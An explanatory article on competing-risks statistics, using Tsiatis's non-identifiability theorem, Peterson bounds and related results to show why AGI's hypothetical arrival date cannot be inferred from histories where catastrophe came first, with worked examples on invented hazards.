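# Why the date AGI would have arrived cannot be read off a world where catastrophe came first

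## What is a latent arrival time, and which part of it can be observed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of human intellectual work. Forecasters mostly give a date for its arrival, or a probability that it will arrive by a date. Some events, such as a nuclear war that permanently ended advanced industry, would stop anyone from ever building it. If such an event came first, nobody would learn when AGI would have arrived, or whether it could have arrived at all. Statisticians call problems of this form competing risks, and have worked on them since the eighteenth century, mostly in the study of causes of death.

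In two imaginary worlds, AI research looks equally promising until a catastrophe permanently ends it in 2050. Without the catastrophe, researchers in the first world would have built AGI in 2051, while in the second no amount of further work would have produced it. A catastrophe preempts AGI if AGI would otherwise have arrived later, so it did so only in the first world. The historical record of both worlds would show a catastrophe in 2050 and no AGI, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

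### Events that hide one another

Competing risks are events of which an observer can see only the first, because the first prevents the others. *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979), a survey for the US National Center for Health Statistics, traces the subject to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli and the debate over compulsory protection against smallpox. Bernoulli wanted to know how many more people would survive to each age if nobody died of the disease. He worked from a life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had computed in 1693 from the records of the city of Breslau. But he also needed to know, for example, when a child who died of smallpox at six would have died of something else, and nobody could observe that.

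Bernoulli filled the gap with assumptions. He assumed that each year smallpox attacked one in eight of the people who had not yet had it and killed one in eight of those it attacked. He also assumed that people spared from smallpox would die of other causes at the same rate as everyone else. He calculated that without smallpox, about 678 of 1,300 newborns would reach the age of twenty, compared with 598 in Halley's table. The eighty extra survivors depend on the assumptions as well as the table. If smallpox mostly killed children too frail to live long anyway, there would be fewer extra survivors, but the table of actual deaths would be the same.

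The age at which each smallpox victim would otherwise have died, which Bernoulli could not observe, is a latent time. AGI's latent arrival time is the date AGI would have arrived if no competing event had come first. Tsiatis (1975) calls such times "potential survival times" in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, the paper with the central theorem on the subject, and Lindqvist (2006) calls them "latent failure times" in *Competing Risks*. Unlike a date of death, AGI's latent arrival time can be "never", since perhaps no amount of undisturbed research would produce AGI.

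### Two dates and one observation

Write A for the latent arrival time of AGI and C for that of the catastrophe, both in years from today, with A = ∞ standing for "never". The notation takes for granted that every history carries both dates. An observer sees only the earlier one,

T = min(A, C),

together with its type, that is, whether it was AGI or a catastrophe. (The two dates coincide exactly with probability zero, so ties drop out.) In calendar years the 2051 world has A = 2051 and C = 2050, the never world has A = ∞ and C = 2050, and both yield the observation "2050, catastrophe". The concealment also runs the other way. If AGI arrives in 2040, a catastrophe may still follow, but it will happen in a world that AGI has changed, and its date is no longer C.

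Two kinds of probability follow from this set-up, and forecasts often leave unclear which of them is meant. The crude probability of AGI by year t is the chance that AGI arrives by then and comes first, with all risks operating: P(A ≤ t and A < C). The net probability is the chance that AGI would arrive by then if nothing could cut the research short: P(A ≤ t). A simple identity connects them:

P(A ≤ t) = P(A ≤ t and A < C) + P(C < A ≤ t).

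The last term covers the histories in which a catastrophe came first and AGI would have followed by year t. It includes the 2051 world for every t from 2051 onwards, but does not include the never world for any t. We can estimate the crude probability from observation, because we see AGI when it comes first, but we cannot estimate the last term this way. Birnbaum plots the possible pairs of dates as points on a plane and traces the whole difficulty to a triangle of that plane, whose probability nobody can estimate from only the first date and which event happened then.

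The cause-specific hazard of AGI also describes what an observer can see. It is the rate at which AGI arrives at a given moment, among histories in which neither event has yet occurred. More precisely, it is the chance that AGI comes first between t and t + Δ, given that T > t, divided by Δ as Δ shrinks to zero. The catastrophe has its own cause-specific hazard, and the two add up to the rate at which the first event of either kind occurs.

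Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the distribution of what they can observe determines it uniquely. Cause-specific hazards and crude probabilities are the basic identifiable quantities in competing-risks studies (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020, *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data*). Tsiatis proved that the net probability is not identifiable without an assumption about how A and C depend on each other.

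Papers in this literature use the word "crude" in somewhat different ways to express the same information. Tsiatis's crude function is the chance of surviving past t and then dying of the cause in question. Subtracting its value at t from its value at zero gives the crude probability by t. Birnbaum's "crude life" describes the dates only among the cases that ended in one particular way, so it must be combined with the share of cases that did. Lindqvist calls the crude probability a sub-distribution function, while Bakoyannis and colleagues call it the cumulative incidence function.

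### An example with invented figures

Suppose that, as long as neither event has happened, the hazard is 0.03 a year for AGI and 0.01 a year for catastrophe. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A hazard is a rate, so describing 0.03 as "3% a year" is a slight approximation. The exact chance that AGI arrives in the first year, before any catastrophe, is 2.94%, because the hazard of 0.03 applies only until one of the two events happens, which may be partway through the year.

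The chance that neither event has happened by year t comes first. Cut the t years into n equal stretches. In each stretch something happens with probability of about 0.04t/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − 0.04t/n)ⁿ. As the stretches become shorter and more numerous, this expression approaches

exp(−0.04t).

For AGI to come first at around time u, the world has to reach u with neither event, which has probability exp(−0.04u), and AGI then has to arrive in the next short stretch du, which has probability 0.03 du. Adding up over all u from 0 to t gives the crude probability of AGI:

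∫₀ᵗ 0.03 exp(−0.04u) du = (0.03/0.04)(1 − exp(−0.04t)) = 0.75(1 − exp(−0.04t)).

The same steps give 0.25(1 − exp(−0.04t)) for a catastrophe that comes first.

| Years from today | Neither has happened | AGI came first | Catastrophe came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.0% | 24.7% | 8.2% |
| 25 | 36.8% | 47.4% | 15.8% |
| 50 | 13.5% | 64.8% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 73.6% | 24.5% |

As t grows, the exponential vanishes, and the histories split into 75% in which AGI comes first and 25% in which a catastrophe does, matching the 3-to-1 ratio of the hazards. Because that ratio is constant, the date of the first event gives no information about its type. Catastrophe comes first in a quarter of the histories that end in their fifth year and in a quarter of those that end in their ninetieth. The median wait for the first event is a little over 17 years.

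None of the percentages in the table is a net probability, meaning a probability for a world without catastrophes. The 0.03 is the rate at which AGI arrives in histories that are still open, and it doesn't measure what would have followed in histories that a catastrophe has closed. Lindqvist calls this the crude rate, calls the rate in a world without catastrophes the net rate, and shows that the two are equal when the latent times are independent. They need not be independent here. If states sometimes went to war to stop a rival's nearly finished AGI project, and the war ended AI research everywhere, catastrophes would strike histories in which AGI was close. Without catastrophes, AGI would then tend to arrive sooner than a steady 3% a year implies, even though every figure in the table could be the same.

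### What counts as AGI, and as a catastrophe

A and C stand for dates only once the events are defined, and the definition of AGI is far from settled. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), noted that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

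Researchers disagree as well. In early October 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 of them, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% (23 people) answered that such a system already exists and 3.9% (four people) that nobody can build one. With so few respondents, the shares are rough and don't amount to a consensus of the field. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the "already exists" answers as a sign of lasting disagreement over what AGI means and how mature it is. In the view of the 23, AGI came first and A is in the past, so its date is no longer latent, while the four would put A at "never".

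Wording alone can move the forecast date of AGI by decades. In a survey for which the research group AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey team could not clearly explain why the gap was so wide. A theory of latent times cannot determine which of these definitions to use, but it needs one that assigns a date, or "never", to every possible history. The invented example assumes a definition strict enough that AGI has not yet arrived.

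"Catastrophe" needs just as careful a definition, because in everyday use the word covers many events that do not compete with AGI. C is the date of the first event that permanently ends the attempt to build AGI while AGI does not yet exist. An engineered plague could be such an event, and so, formally, could a permanent worldwide ban, although few people would call the ban a catastrophe. A war that destroys the chip factories for thirty years does not qualify, because it only delays AGI, whose arrival can still be observed. A disaster caused by AGI does not qualify either, because AGI came first. The same survey found a median estimate of 10% for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power, but that figure should not be used for C because it can include disasters caused by AGI.

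### Too little data, and the wrong kind

One obstacle to learning the distribution of A is a shortage of data. A medical statistician has thousands of patients, but humanity has one unfinished history, and all anyone has observed is that T is later than today. Under the constant hazards of the example, the chance of getting through t quiet years depends only on the sum of the two hazards. Quiet years are therefore some evidence that the sum is small, but they cannot show how it divides between AGI and catastrophe. The swapped figures, 0.01 for AGI and 0.03 for catastrophe, would fit the quiet years equally well.

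We could fix this shortage with data from many planets like ours, each with the hazards of the example and each followed until its first event. With 100 planets, an estimate of the 75% share would typically be off by about four percentage points. With a million planets, it would be off by about 0.04 points, and we would know the crude probability for every year almost exactly.

The other obstacle would remain, because about 250,000 of the million rows would end in catastrophe and have no date for AGI. A second million planets would add about 250,000 more blanks. Filling every blank with the year after the catastrophe, or with "never", would leave all the observed entries unchanged. Birnbaum supposes practically unlimited numbers of observations and still finds that the latent dates cannot be determined. Tsiatis likewise assumes that the crude functions are "known precisely" before asking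 what can be learned from them. Non-identifiability would therefore persist even if the sample were large and free of noise.

We have only one history, so a forecaster's stated probabilities take the place of data. A forecaster who assigns a crude probability to each event for every future year has supplied the equivalent of the million planets. The hazards of 0.03 and 0.01 are a compact way to state such probabilities. These forecasts rest on judgement and may be badly wrong, but that hardly matters for the question about latent dates, because crude and net probabilities would differ even if every forecast were perfectly calibrated.

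Forecasters rarely say whether their probabilities are crude or net. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, as Inc. Russia reported, and his figure could be either. The difference is small over so short a period. In the invented example, a catastrophe comes first within two years in only about 2% of histories. Over the 72 years from 2026 to the survey's date of 2098, the share is about 24%, and a forecaster who does not say which probability is meant has either ignored those histories or assumed arrival dates for them without saying how.

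## What did Tsiatis prove, and how does the proof work?

A result Tsiatis proved in 1975 implies that the record cannot show when AGI would have arrived in histories where catastrophe came first. His paper concerns an animal exposed to any number of causes of death, but two are enough for AGI and catastrophe.

In Theorem 1, Tsiatis proves how to derive the crude probabilities from the joint distribution of the latent dates, which gives the probability of every combination of a date for AGI and a date for catastrophe. In Theorem 2, he starts from the crude probabilities and constructs latent dates that would produce them. These dates are always independent of each other, even if the real ones are not.

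### From the latent dates to the record

Let H(a, c) = P(A > a and C > c) be the probability that AGI's latent date is after a and the catastrophe's is after c. This function determines the joint distribution of A and C. Setting c to zero removes the condition on the catastrophe, so the net probability of AGI by t is 1 − H(t, 0). Setting both arguments to t gives the probability that neither event has happened by t, S(t) = H(t, t). Let F(t) and G(t) be the crude probabilities of AGI and catastrophe by t.

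Tsiatis assumes that H has continuous partial derivatives, which means that it changes smoothly as either argument changes. Theorem 1 is then

F′(t) = −∂H/∂a, taken at a = c = t,

and the matching formula with ∂H/∂c holds for G. The crude probability of AGI grows at t exactly as fast as H falls when a moves forward from t and c stays where it is.

To prove this, take a short stretch of time from t to t + h. Over the stretch, F grows by the chance that AGI arrives in it while the catastrophe is still to come:

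F(t + h) − F(t) = P(t < A ≤ t + h and C > A).

The condition C > A is awkward because both dates vary. Tsiatis therefore traps this probability between two others that H gives directly. If A lies beyond t and C lies beyond A, then C lies beyond t as well, so

F(t + h) − F(t) ≤ P(t < A ≤ t + h and C > t) = H(t, t) − H(t + h, t).

For the lower limit, choose a fixed number k larger than h. Whenever A is at most t + h and C lies beyond t + k, the catastrophe is bound to come after AGI, so

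F(t + h) − F(t) ≥ P(t < A ≤ t + h and C > t + k) = H(t, t + k) − H(t + h, t + k).

Now we divide everything by h and let h shrink to zero. The upper bound becomes −∂H/∂a at (t, t), and the lower bound becomes −∂H/∂a at (t, t + k). F′(t) lies between them. Then we let k shrink to zero too. Because the derivative is continuous, the lower bound approaches the upper one, so F′(t) equals −∂H/∂a at (t, t).

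Birnbaum reaches the same formula by differentiating an integral over the plane of possible dates, with A on the horizontal axis and C on the vertical axis. Histories in which AGI comes first lie above the diagonal A = C. When t increases slightly, F gains the probability in a thin vertical strip that runs up from the diagonal, and G gains the probability in a thin horizontal strip that runs right from it. The record depends only on the total probability in each strip. The horizontal strip at C = 2050 contains the 2051 world near the diagonal and the never world at its far end, so moving probability from one to the other does not change G.

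Dividing F′(t) by S(t) gives the cause-specific hazard of AGI. If the dates in the invented example are independent with hazards 0.03 and 0.01, then H(a, c) = exp(−0.03a − 0.01c), and Theorem 1 gives F′(t) = 0.03 exp(−0.04t). Dividing by S(t) = exp(−0.04t) gives 0.03, which matches the hazard assumed for AGI.

### Independent dates that fit any record

Suppose next that someone knows F and G perfectly and knows nothing else about H. From these two functions she can calculate S(t) = 1 − F(t) − G(t) and both cause-specific hazards,

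α(t) = F′(t)/S(t) and γ(t) = G′(t)/S(t).

Theorem 2 uses these as the hazards of two invented, independent dates, A\* with hazard α and C\* with hazard γ. A\* falls after t with probability exp(−∫₀ᵗ α(u) du), and likewise for C\* with γ. Tsiatis has to show that an observer who saw only the earlier of the two dates, and which one it was, would find exactly the F and G that Tsiatis started with.

The invented dates are independent, so the chance that both fall after t is the product of their separate chances, exp(−∫₀ᵗ (α(u) + γ(u)) du). The sum α + γ equals −S′/S because F + G = 1 − S. The integral of −S′/S from 0 to t is −log S(t), so the product is S(t), which is also the chance that both real dates fall after t.

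For A\* to come first around time u, both invented dates must lie beyond u, which has probability S(u), and A\* must then fall in the next short stretch du, which has probability α(u) du. Their product is S(u)α(u) du, which equals F′(u) du by the definition of α. Adding up from 0 to t gives F(t). The same steps with γ give G(t), which completes the proof.

By Theorem 1, independence makes each net hazard equal to the corresponding cause-specific hazard. Lindqvist adds that only one independent pair can therefore match the record. This pair is the independent equivalent of the record. One of the pair's dates may be "never" with positive probability. That happens to A\* when the hazard of AGI falls so fast that its integral is finite.

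The hazards in the invented example are constant, so in the independent equivalent AGI has a hazard of 0.03 per year and a net probability of 1 − exp(−0.03t) by year t. The net probability reaches 50% after ln 2/0.03, or 23.1 years, and the crude probability reaches 50% after 27.5 years.

Under independence, if a catastrophe closes a history in year 20, AGI's remaining wait follows the same hazard as in histories still open in year 20. Since this hazard is constant in the example, half of all preempted AGIs would have arrived within 23.1 years of the catastrophe, and the average wait would have been 33.3 years.

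### Other dates that fit the same record

We can replace that rule without touching the record. Leave every first event as it is, and suppose that after a catastrophe AGI would have followed at some other constant rate r instead of 0.03. AGI's latent date then lies beyond t in two kinds of history: those in which nothing has happened by t, and those in which a catastrophe struck at some earlier time u and the remaining wait exceeds t − u. Adding them up,

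P(A > t) = exp(−0.04t) + ∫₀ᵗ 0.01 exp(−0.04u) exp(−r(t − u)) du.

With r = 0.03 this reduces to exp(−0.03t), the independent equivalent. If r is 0.06, the average wait after a catastrophe falls from 33.3 years to 16.7, as might happen if wars break out over nearly finished AGI projects. If r is 0.015, the average wait rises to 66.7 years, which might be the case if catastrophes mostly strike civilisations whose research is going badly.

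| Years from today | AGI came first (crude) | Net, average wait 16.7 years | Net, independent dates (33.3 years) | Net, average wait 66.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% | 26.9% | 25.9% | 25.4% |
| 25 | 47.4% | 56.0% | 52.8% | 50.4% |
| 50 | 64.8% | 82.2% | 77.7% | 73.0% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 97.4% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Median | 27.5 years | 21.3 years | 23.1 years | 24.7 years |

The crude column is the same whichever of the three net columns is true. Every positive value of r gives another account that fits the crude column, and r need not be constant. The limits on the net probability are further apart than the values in these three columns.

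The accounts with r = 0.06 and r = 0.015 both have dependent dates, and they also produce the same observations as each other. *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (2022) cites a 2014 proof by Wang that two dependent models with different net distributions can produce identical observations. So a forecaster who rejects the equivalent independent model because they are certain the dates are dependent still can't determine a single net distribution from the observations.

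### Why a good fit does not confirm independence

Tsiatis was criticizing a practice he had noticed in mortality studies. Researchers assumed that causes of death were independent, calculated crude survival functions on that basis, and reported that these agreed with the observed ones. Theorem 2 shows that every possible set of smooth crude functions has an independent model that reproduces it, even when the set comes from strongly dependent dates. The agreement would have appeared whether or not the causes were independent, so it is not evidence for independence. Tsiatis adds that it also gives no reason to think the net estimates are realistic.

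The same point holds for someone who reasons in probabilities. By Bayes' rule, observations change the odds between two hypotheses only if they are more likely under one than the other. Here they are exactly as likely under the independent equivalent as under either dependent account in the table. A forecaster who thought dependence twice as plausible as independence before seeing the million planets' records should still think so afterwards.

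Suppose a researcher assumes that the two dates are independent and that both hazards are constant, and this model does not fit the observed crude functions. She can conclude that at least one hazard changes over time, but not that the dates are dependent, because a model with independent dates and varying hazards would fit perfectly.

### Tsiatis's own example

Tsiatis illustrated the danger with a joint distribution chosen, as he says, for its simplicity rather than its realism. The chance that risk 1 would strike after s and risk 2 after t is

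H(s, t) = exp(−λs − μt − δst).

Setting t to zero leaves exp(−λs), so the true net distribution for risk 1 is exponential with hazard λ, whatever δ is. The two dates depend on each other only through the last term, so they are independent when δ is zero. When δ is above zero, an individual whose date for risk 2 lies beyond t faces a hazard of λ + δt from risk 1, so individuals with later dates for risk 2 tend to have earlier dates for risk 1.

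By Theorem 1, the cause-specific hazard of risk 1 at age u is λ + δu. The independence calculation uses this as the net hazard, which gives a survival curve of exp(−λt − δt²/2) instead of the true exp(−λt). With λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, which are among the values Tsiatis uses, the true median for risk 1 is 6.9 time units, but the independence calculation gives 4.7. For risk 2, the true median is 3.5 and the calculated one is 3.0. The gap widens with age. In a world with only risk 1, 36.8% of individuals would live past age 10, but the calculation gives 13.5%.

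The error arises because those still alive at age 10 are a selected group, whose second date lies beyond 10. Their hazard from risk 1 is 0.3, three times what the whole population would face if risk 2 did not exist. The same pattern would arise for AGI if whatever keeps a civilisation safe for a long time, such as good institutions, also speeds up its research. Assuming independence would then give too early a date for AGI.

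Tsiatis also plots the curves for δ = 0.1, which does not define a probability distribution. The density corresponding to H is H(s, t) multiplied by (λ + δt)(μ + δs) − δ. At s = t = 0 the second factor is λμ − δ, so the density is non-negative everywhere only if δ is at most λμ, which is 0.02 here. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives a probability of about −5.3% that both latent dates fall within the first time unit. Birnbaum, retelling the example four years later, restricts δ to values below λμ. The error does not affect the theorems, and δ = 0.02, the largest permitted value, is enough to make Tsiatis's point.

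Assuming independence can also make the estimated date too late. In *Transformation Yielding Reliability Models Based on Independent Random Variables* (1977), Langberg, Quinzi and Proschan use the joint survival function 1/(1 + s + t), in which long waits for one event go with long waits for the other. It arises when each individual has its own pace, which multiplies both hazards. The true net survival function is 1/(1 + t), with a median of 1. The cause-specific hazard is 1/(1 + 2t), which falls faster than the true net hazard of 1/(1 + t) because individuals with a fast pace drop out early from either cause. The independent model with this cause-specific hazard has the survival function 1/√(1 + 2t) and a median of 1.5. If faster technological progress brings forward both AGI and the weapons that could end civilisation, assuming independence would date AGI too late.

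### Who found the result

Lindqvist credits the statistician David Cox with noticing the problem before Tsiatis, for two causes of failure. Cox raised it in 1959, in a paper on exponentially distributed lifetimes, and again in 1962. In 1963, as Birnbaum recounts, Berman showed that crude probabilities determine the net ones if one assumes independence, and derived the independent case of the formula in Theorem 1. Tsiatis treated any number of causes without assuming a particular formula for the lifetimes. Econometricians now often credit both Cox and Tsiatis, and the lecture notes *Heckman and Honoré (1989)* list the result as the "Cox and Tsiatis Nonidentification Theorem".

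Shortly before publication, Tsiatis learned that another statistician, David Rose, had presented apparently similar results at a meeting in St. Louis in August 1974. Birnbaum reproduces an example by Rose that adds to Theorem 2 by showing that dependent dates can have the same net distributions, as well as the same record, as independent ones. Rose starts with two independent dates, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. He picks a small square in the corner of the plane where the first date is early and the second late, and cuts it into four smaller squares. He doubles the probability in two diagonally opposite ones and sets it to zero in the other two. Each row and column of the square keeps its total, so both net distributions stay the same. The record also stays the same, because the first date is earlier than the second everywhere in the square. Only the pairing of early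 first dates with late second dates has changed, which makes the dates dependent.

The same thing can happen below the diagonal, where it would bear on AGI. Suppose a forecaster somehow learned the net distributions of AGI and catastrophe, as well as all the crude probabilities. She would know the chance that undisturbed research produces AGI by 2051, but she might still not know how likely AGI would have been to follow within a year of a catastrophe in 2050. Probability can move between pairs of dates so that catastrophes in 2050 go with later AGI dates and catastrophes in 2060 with earlier ones, while every total stays the same.

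By 1977 the problem was known to affect illnesses that precede death as well as competing causes of death. Two populations of animals can look similar to an experimenter even though the life expectancy of animals that catch a certain disease is twice as high in one population as in the other. In 1991 Martin Crowder wrote of an "identifiability crisis". According to Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2012), in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*, he called the situation "even worse than previously described", because even full knowledge of the net distributions does not determine the joint one. Rose's example had already shown this in a special case.

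Later research has looked for assumptions that restore identification, but it has not overturned the theorem. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) still starts from non-identifiability, and states in its introduction that any restriction yielding more informative answers is untestable.

### Forecasts by calendar year

Forecasts of AGI often give one probability per calendar year, and Theorem 2 does not carry over to them unchanged. Because H is smooth, Tsiatis's theorem leaves out any record in which a single date carries a lump of probability. D. R. Miller relaxed this condition in 1977, and *Converting Dependent Models into Independent ones, Preserving Essential Features* (Langberg and colleagues, 1978) then showed that independent dates can reproduce a record if and only if no single date carries a lump for more than one type of outcome. A lump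 for AGI alone is therefore allowed. For example, if there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives on the day a particular data centre opens, and a catastrophe is no likelier on that day than on any other, then A\* has a 5% chance of falling on that day if it has not come before.

Yearly forecasts break the condition in every year. Suppose a forecaster treats each year as one indivisible date and says that, if neither event has happened yet, AGI comes first in a given year with probability exactly 3% and a catastrophe with probability exactly 1%. If the two dates were independent, with yearly chances p and q, both events would happen in that year with probability pq. The forecast gives ties zero probability, so p or q would have to be zero. But both events have a positive chance in the forecast, so no independent pair of yearly dates fits it. Crowder (1996), in *On assessing independence of Competing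 Risks when failure times are discrete*, called the classic results "incomplete" for discrete times because of this sort of gap.

This is an artefact of the yearly figures, which leave out the order of events within a year, rather than evidence that AGI and catastrophe depend on each other. A forecaster can repair the forecast by choosing an order. If every AGI arrival comes in January and every catastrophe in December, the independent equivalent gives AGI a net chance of 3.00% a year. If the order is reversed, AGI can arrive only in the 99% of open histories that get past the catastrophes, so its net chance rises to 0.03/0.99, or 3.03%. Spreading both events evenly over the year gives 3.02%. The corresponding medians range from 22.5 to 22.8 years.

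Birnbaum describes how Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, in their standard method for estimating survival, treat a death as falling slightly before a loss from observation on the same date. *On a theory of martingales for censoring* (2024) proves that, when the dates are independent, dividing events by cases still open gives the correct net hazard for the event that wins ties. For the other event, the count of open cases must be corrected unless the two events never share a date. In the yearly forecast with AGI winning ties, the net chance of catastrophe is therefore 0.01/0.97, or 1.03%, rather than the stated 1%.

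At a few per cent a year these differences hardly matter, but they grow with the length of the step. If the forecaster in the running example gave figures only by decade, she would report a 24.7% probability that AGI comes first in the first ten years and an 8.2% probability that a catastrophe does. The independent equivalent could then give AGI a net probability for the decade anywhere from 24.7% to 26.9%, depending on the assumed order of events within it. The constant hazards behind her figures give 25.9%. In the table of waits after a catastrophe, the three net figures for ten years range from 25.4% to 26.9%, so reporting only by decade can make the answer as uncertain as real disagreement about the closed histories does.

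## How far apart can the hidden answers be?

Infinitely many accounts of the hidden dates fit the same record, but they can differ only about histories in which catastrophe came first. Peterson's *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions* (1976), published a year after Tsiatis's proof, gives the lowest and highest net probabilities that a given set of crude probabilities allows. Statisticians call these limits the Peterson bounds.

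### The two extremes

For AGI to be still missing at date t in a world without catastrophes, A has to lie beyond t. That is certain in histories where neither event has happened by t, and possible in histories where a catastrophe has. Therefore

P(A > t) = S(t) + P(C ≤ t and A > t).

The last term cannot be negative. It also cannot exceed G(t), the crude probability of catastrophe by t, because it covers only histories in which a catastrophe came first by then. Since S(t) + G(t) = 1 − F(t), the chance that AGI would not have arrived by t satisfies

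S(t) ≤ P(A > t) ≤ 1 − F(t).

P(A > t) is close to the lower limit if AGI was always about to arrive when catastrophe struck, as in the 2051 world. It equals the upper limit if AGI would never have arrived in any history that catastrophe ended. The record is the same in both cases. With hazards of 0.03 for AGI and 0.01 for catastrophe, the limits are as follows.

| Years from today | Lowest chance of no AGI | Chance with independent dates | Highest chance of no AGI | Highest minus lowest |
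|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.0% | 74.1% | 75.3% | 8.2 points |
| 25 | 36.8% | 47.2% | 52.6% | 15.8 points |
| 50 | 13.5% | 22.3% | 35.2% | 21.6 points |
| 100 | 1.8% | 5.0% | 26.4% | 24.5 points |
| Median date of AGI | 17.3 years | 23.1 years | 27.5 years | 10.1 years |

If we count from October 2026, the median arrival date could fall anywhere from early 2044 to spring 2054. Later percentiles are even less certain. The date by which AGI would have arrived with 80% probability ranges from 40 years away to never, because at the late extreme AGI arrives in only 75% of histories.

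Every value between the limits is also possible. In the previous section, AGI arrived at a constant rate r after a catastrophe. As r rises from zero, the chance of no AGI by year 50 falls smoothly from 35.2% towards 13.5%, and it is 22.3% at r = 0.03.

If the dates of AGI and catastrophe are independent, the chance of no AGI is near the top of the possible range at 10 years and near the bottom at 100 years. Under this assumption, after a catastrophe in year 8, AGI would have been another 33 years away on average, so it would rarely have arrived by year 10. By year 100, nearly all the preempted AGIs would have arrived.

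The two extremes assume more than is needed to reach the limits at a single date. The chance that AGI has not arrived by year 50 is lowest if AGI would have followed every earlier catastrophe by then, however long the wait. It is highest if AGI would have arrived after year 50 in all those cases, even if only in year 51.

### Why the gap equals the chance of catastrophe

The upper limit minus the lower is 1 − F(t) − S(t), which equals G(t), so the last column of the table is the crude probability of catastrophe. If both hazards are constant, α for AGI and γ for catastrophe, the gap cannot exceed γ/(α + γ), the probability that catastrophe comes first. The gap is therefore small for a forecaster who expects AGI soon and thinks an earlier catastrophe unlikely. With hazards of 0.2 a year for AGI and 0.001 a year for catastrophe, the gap stays below half a percentage point, and the earliest and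 latest possible medians, both about three and a half years away, are nine days apart.

She can also limit the gap without forecasting AGI, because G(t) is at most P(C ≤ t), the chance that a catastrophe would strike by t if AGI could not come first. If she puts the chance that something other than AGI permanently ends the research within a century at 5%, the limits are at most five percentage points apart throughout that century.

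When AGI is far off, a small gap in probability can still be a large gap in years. With annual hazards of 0.005 for AGI and 0.0005 for catastrophe, AGI's median arrival time could be anywhere from 126 to 145 years away. At year 126, the highest and lowest possible probabilities that AGI would have arrived differ by only 4.5 percentage points.

*Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* calls the Peterson bounds "wide and uninformative", a complaint statisticians often make. The complaint is fair for medical data, where competing events are usually common. It also applies to the other hidden date in the running example, the date of catastrophe. The gap between the bounds for catastrophe equals the crude probability of AGI, so the chance that no catastrophe would have struck within 50 years in a world without AGI could be anything from 13.5% to 78.4%.

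### Curves that lie within the limits but are impossible

Suppose a forecaster accepts the crude probabilities of the running example and says that, without catastrophes, the chance of no AGI would be 40% at year 25 and 35% at year 50. Each figure is within its limits, but they cannot both be right. In 17.4% of histories, AGI arrives between years 25 and 50, before any catastrophe. The chance of no AGI must therefore fall by at least 17.4 points between those years, but hers falls by only 5. If she keeps 40% for year 25, her figure for year 50 can be at most 22.6%.

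Over every stretch of time, the chance of no AGI must fall at least as fast as the crude probability of AGI rises. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit Crowder with noticing this restriction. Crowder also tried to list all the conditions that a possible curve must meet, but his list ruled out some possible curves and allowed some impossible ones. Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A characterization of marginal distributions of (possibly dependent) lifetime variables*, gave the complete list. A curve must stay within the limits, fall fast enough, and touch the lower limit only lightly. If it followed the lower limit over a whole stretch of time, AGI would have to arrive at the same moment as each catastrophe in that stretch, and then the catastrophe would not have come first.

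They also proved that any possible curve for one event is compatible with any possible curve for the other. A forecaster who learned the entire net distribution of catastrophe would therefore be no closer to knowing AGI's.

The restriction on how fast the curve falls can be powerful when combined with an assumption about its shape. In one example, machines fail at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time, and an inspector removes at the start every machine that would have failed before age 1. An analyst knows that the rate is constant but does not know how the inspector chooses. The Peterson bounds alone allow any rate from about 0.14 to 1. The restriction rules out every rate below 1, because the remaining machines fail so often just after age 1 that no lower constant rate could account for the failures. The analyst can therefore conclude that the rate is exactly 1.

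The same assumption helps less in the running example. If AGI's net hazard is constant, it must be at least 0.03, since AGI already comes first at that rate, and below 0.04, since at 0.04 no catastrophe could come first. Bedford and Meilijson show that every rate in between is possible. Assuming independence gives a hazard of 0.03 and a median of 23.1 years, the latest median that a constant net hazard allows. Bedford and Meilijson warn engineers that assuming independence can likewise give the most optimistic estimate of a component's lifetime, which is dangerous if the engineers mistake it for a typical one.

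The assumption rules out the previous section's account with an average wait of 66.7 years, because that account's net hazard starts at 0.03 and gradually falls towards 0.015.

### Limits on how much a catastrophe can reveal

Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, narrowed the bounds without choosing a shape for the curve. They compared two hazards at the same date. Translated to AGI, one is α(t), the hazard in histories that are still open. The other is the hazard AGI would have had in histories that a catastrophe had already closed, if it had not arrived in the meantime. Write ρ(t) for the second divided by the first, and N(t) for P(A > t). Then

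−N′(t) = α(t)S(t) + ρ(t)α(t)(N(t) − S(t)).

The first term on the right is the rate at which AGI arrives in open histories. The second is the rate at which it would have arrived in closed ones, and N(t) − S(t) is the share of histories that are closed and in which AGI would not yet have arrived. If ρ is known at every date, the equation has only one solution. Setting ρ to 1 at every date gives the independent equivalent, and setting it to 0 gives the highest chance of no AGI. As ρ grows without limit, the solution approaches the lowest chance.

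Slud and Rubinstein suggest assuming only that ρ always lies between one half and two. A larger ρ always means a smaller chance of no AGI, so those two values set the limits even if the true ρ changes over time. In the running example, they correspond to the previous section's rates of 0.015 and 0.06 after a catastrophe. The chance of no AGI by year 50 then lies between 17.8% and 27.0%, a range less than half as wide as before.

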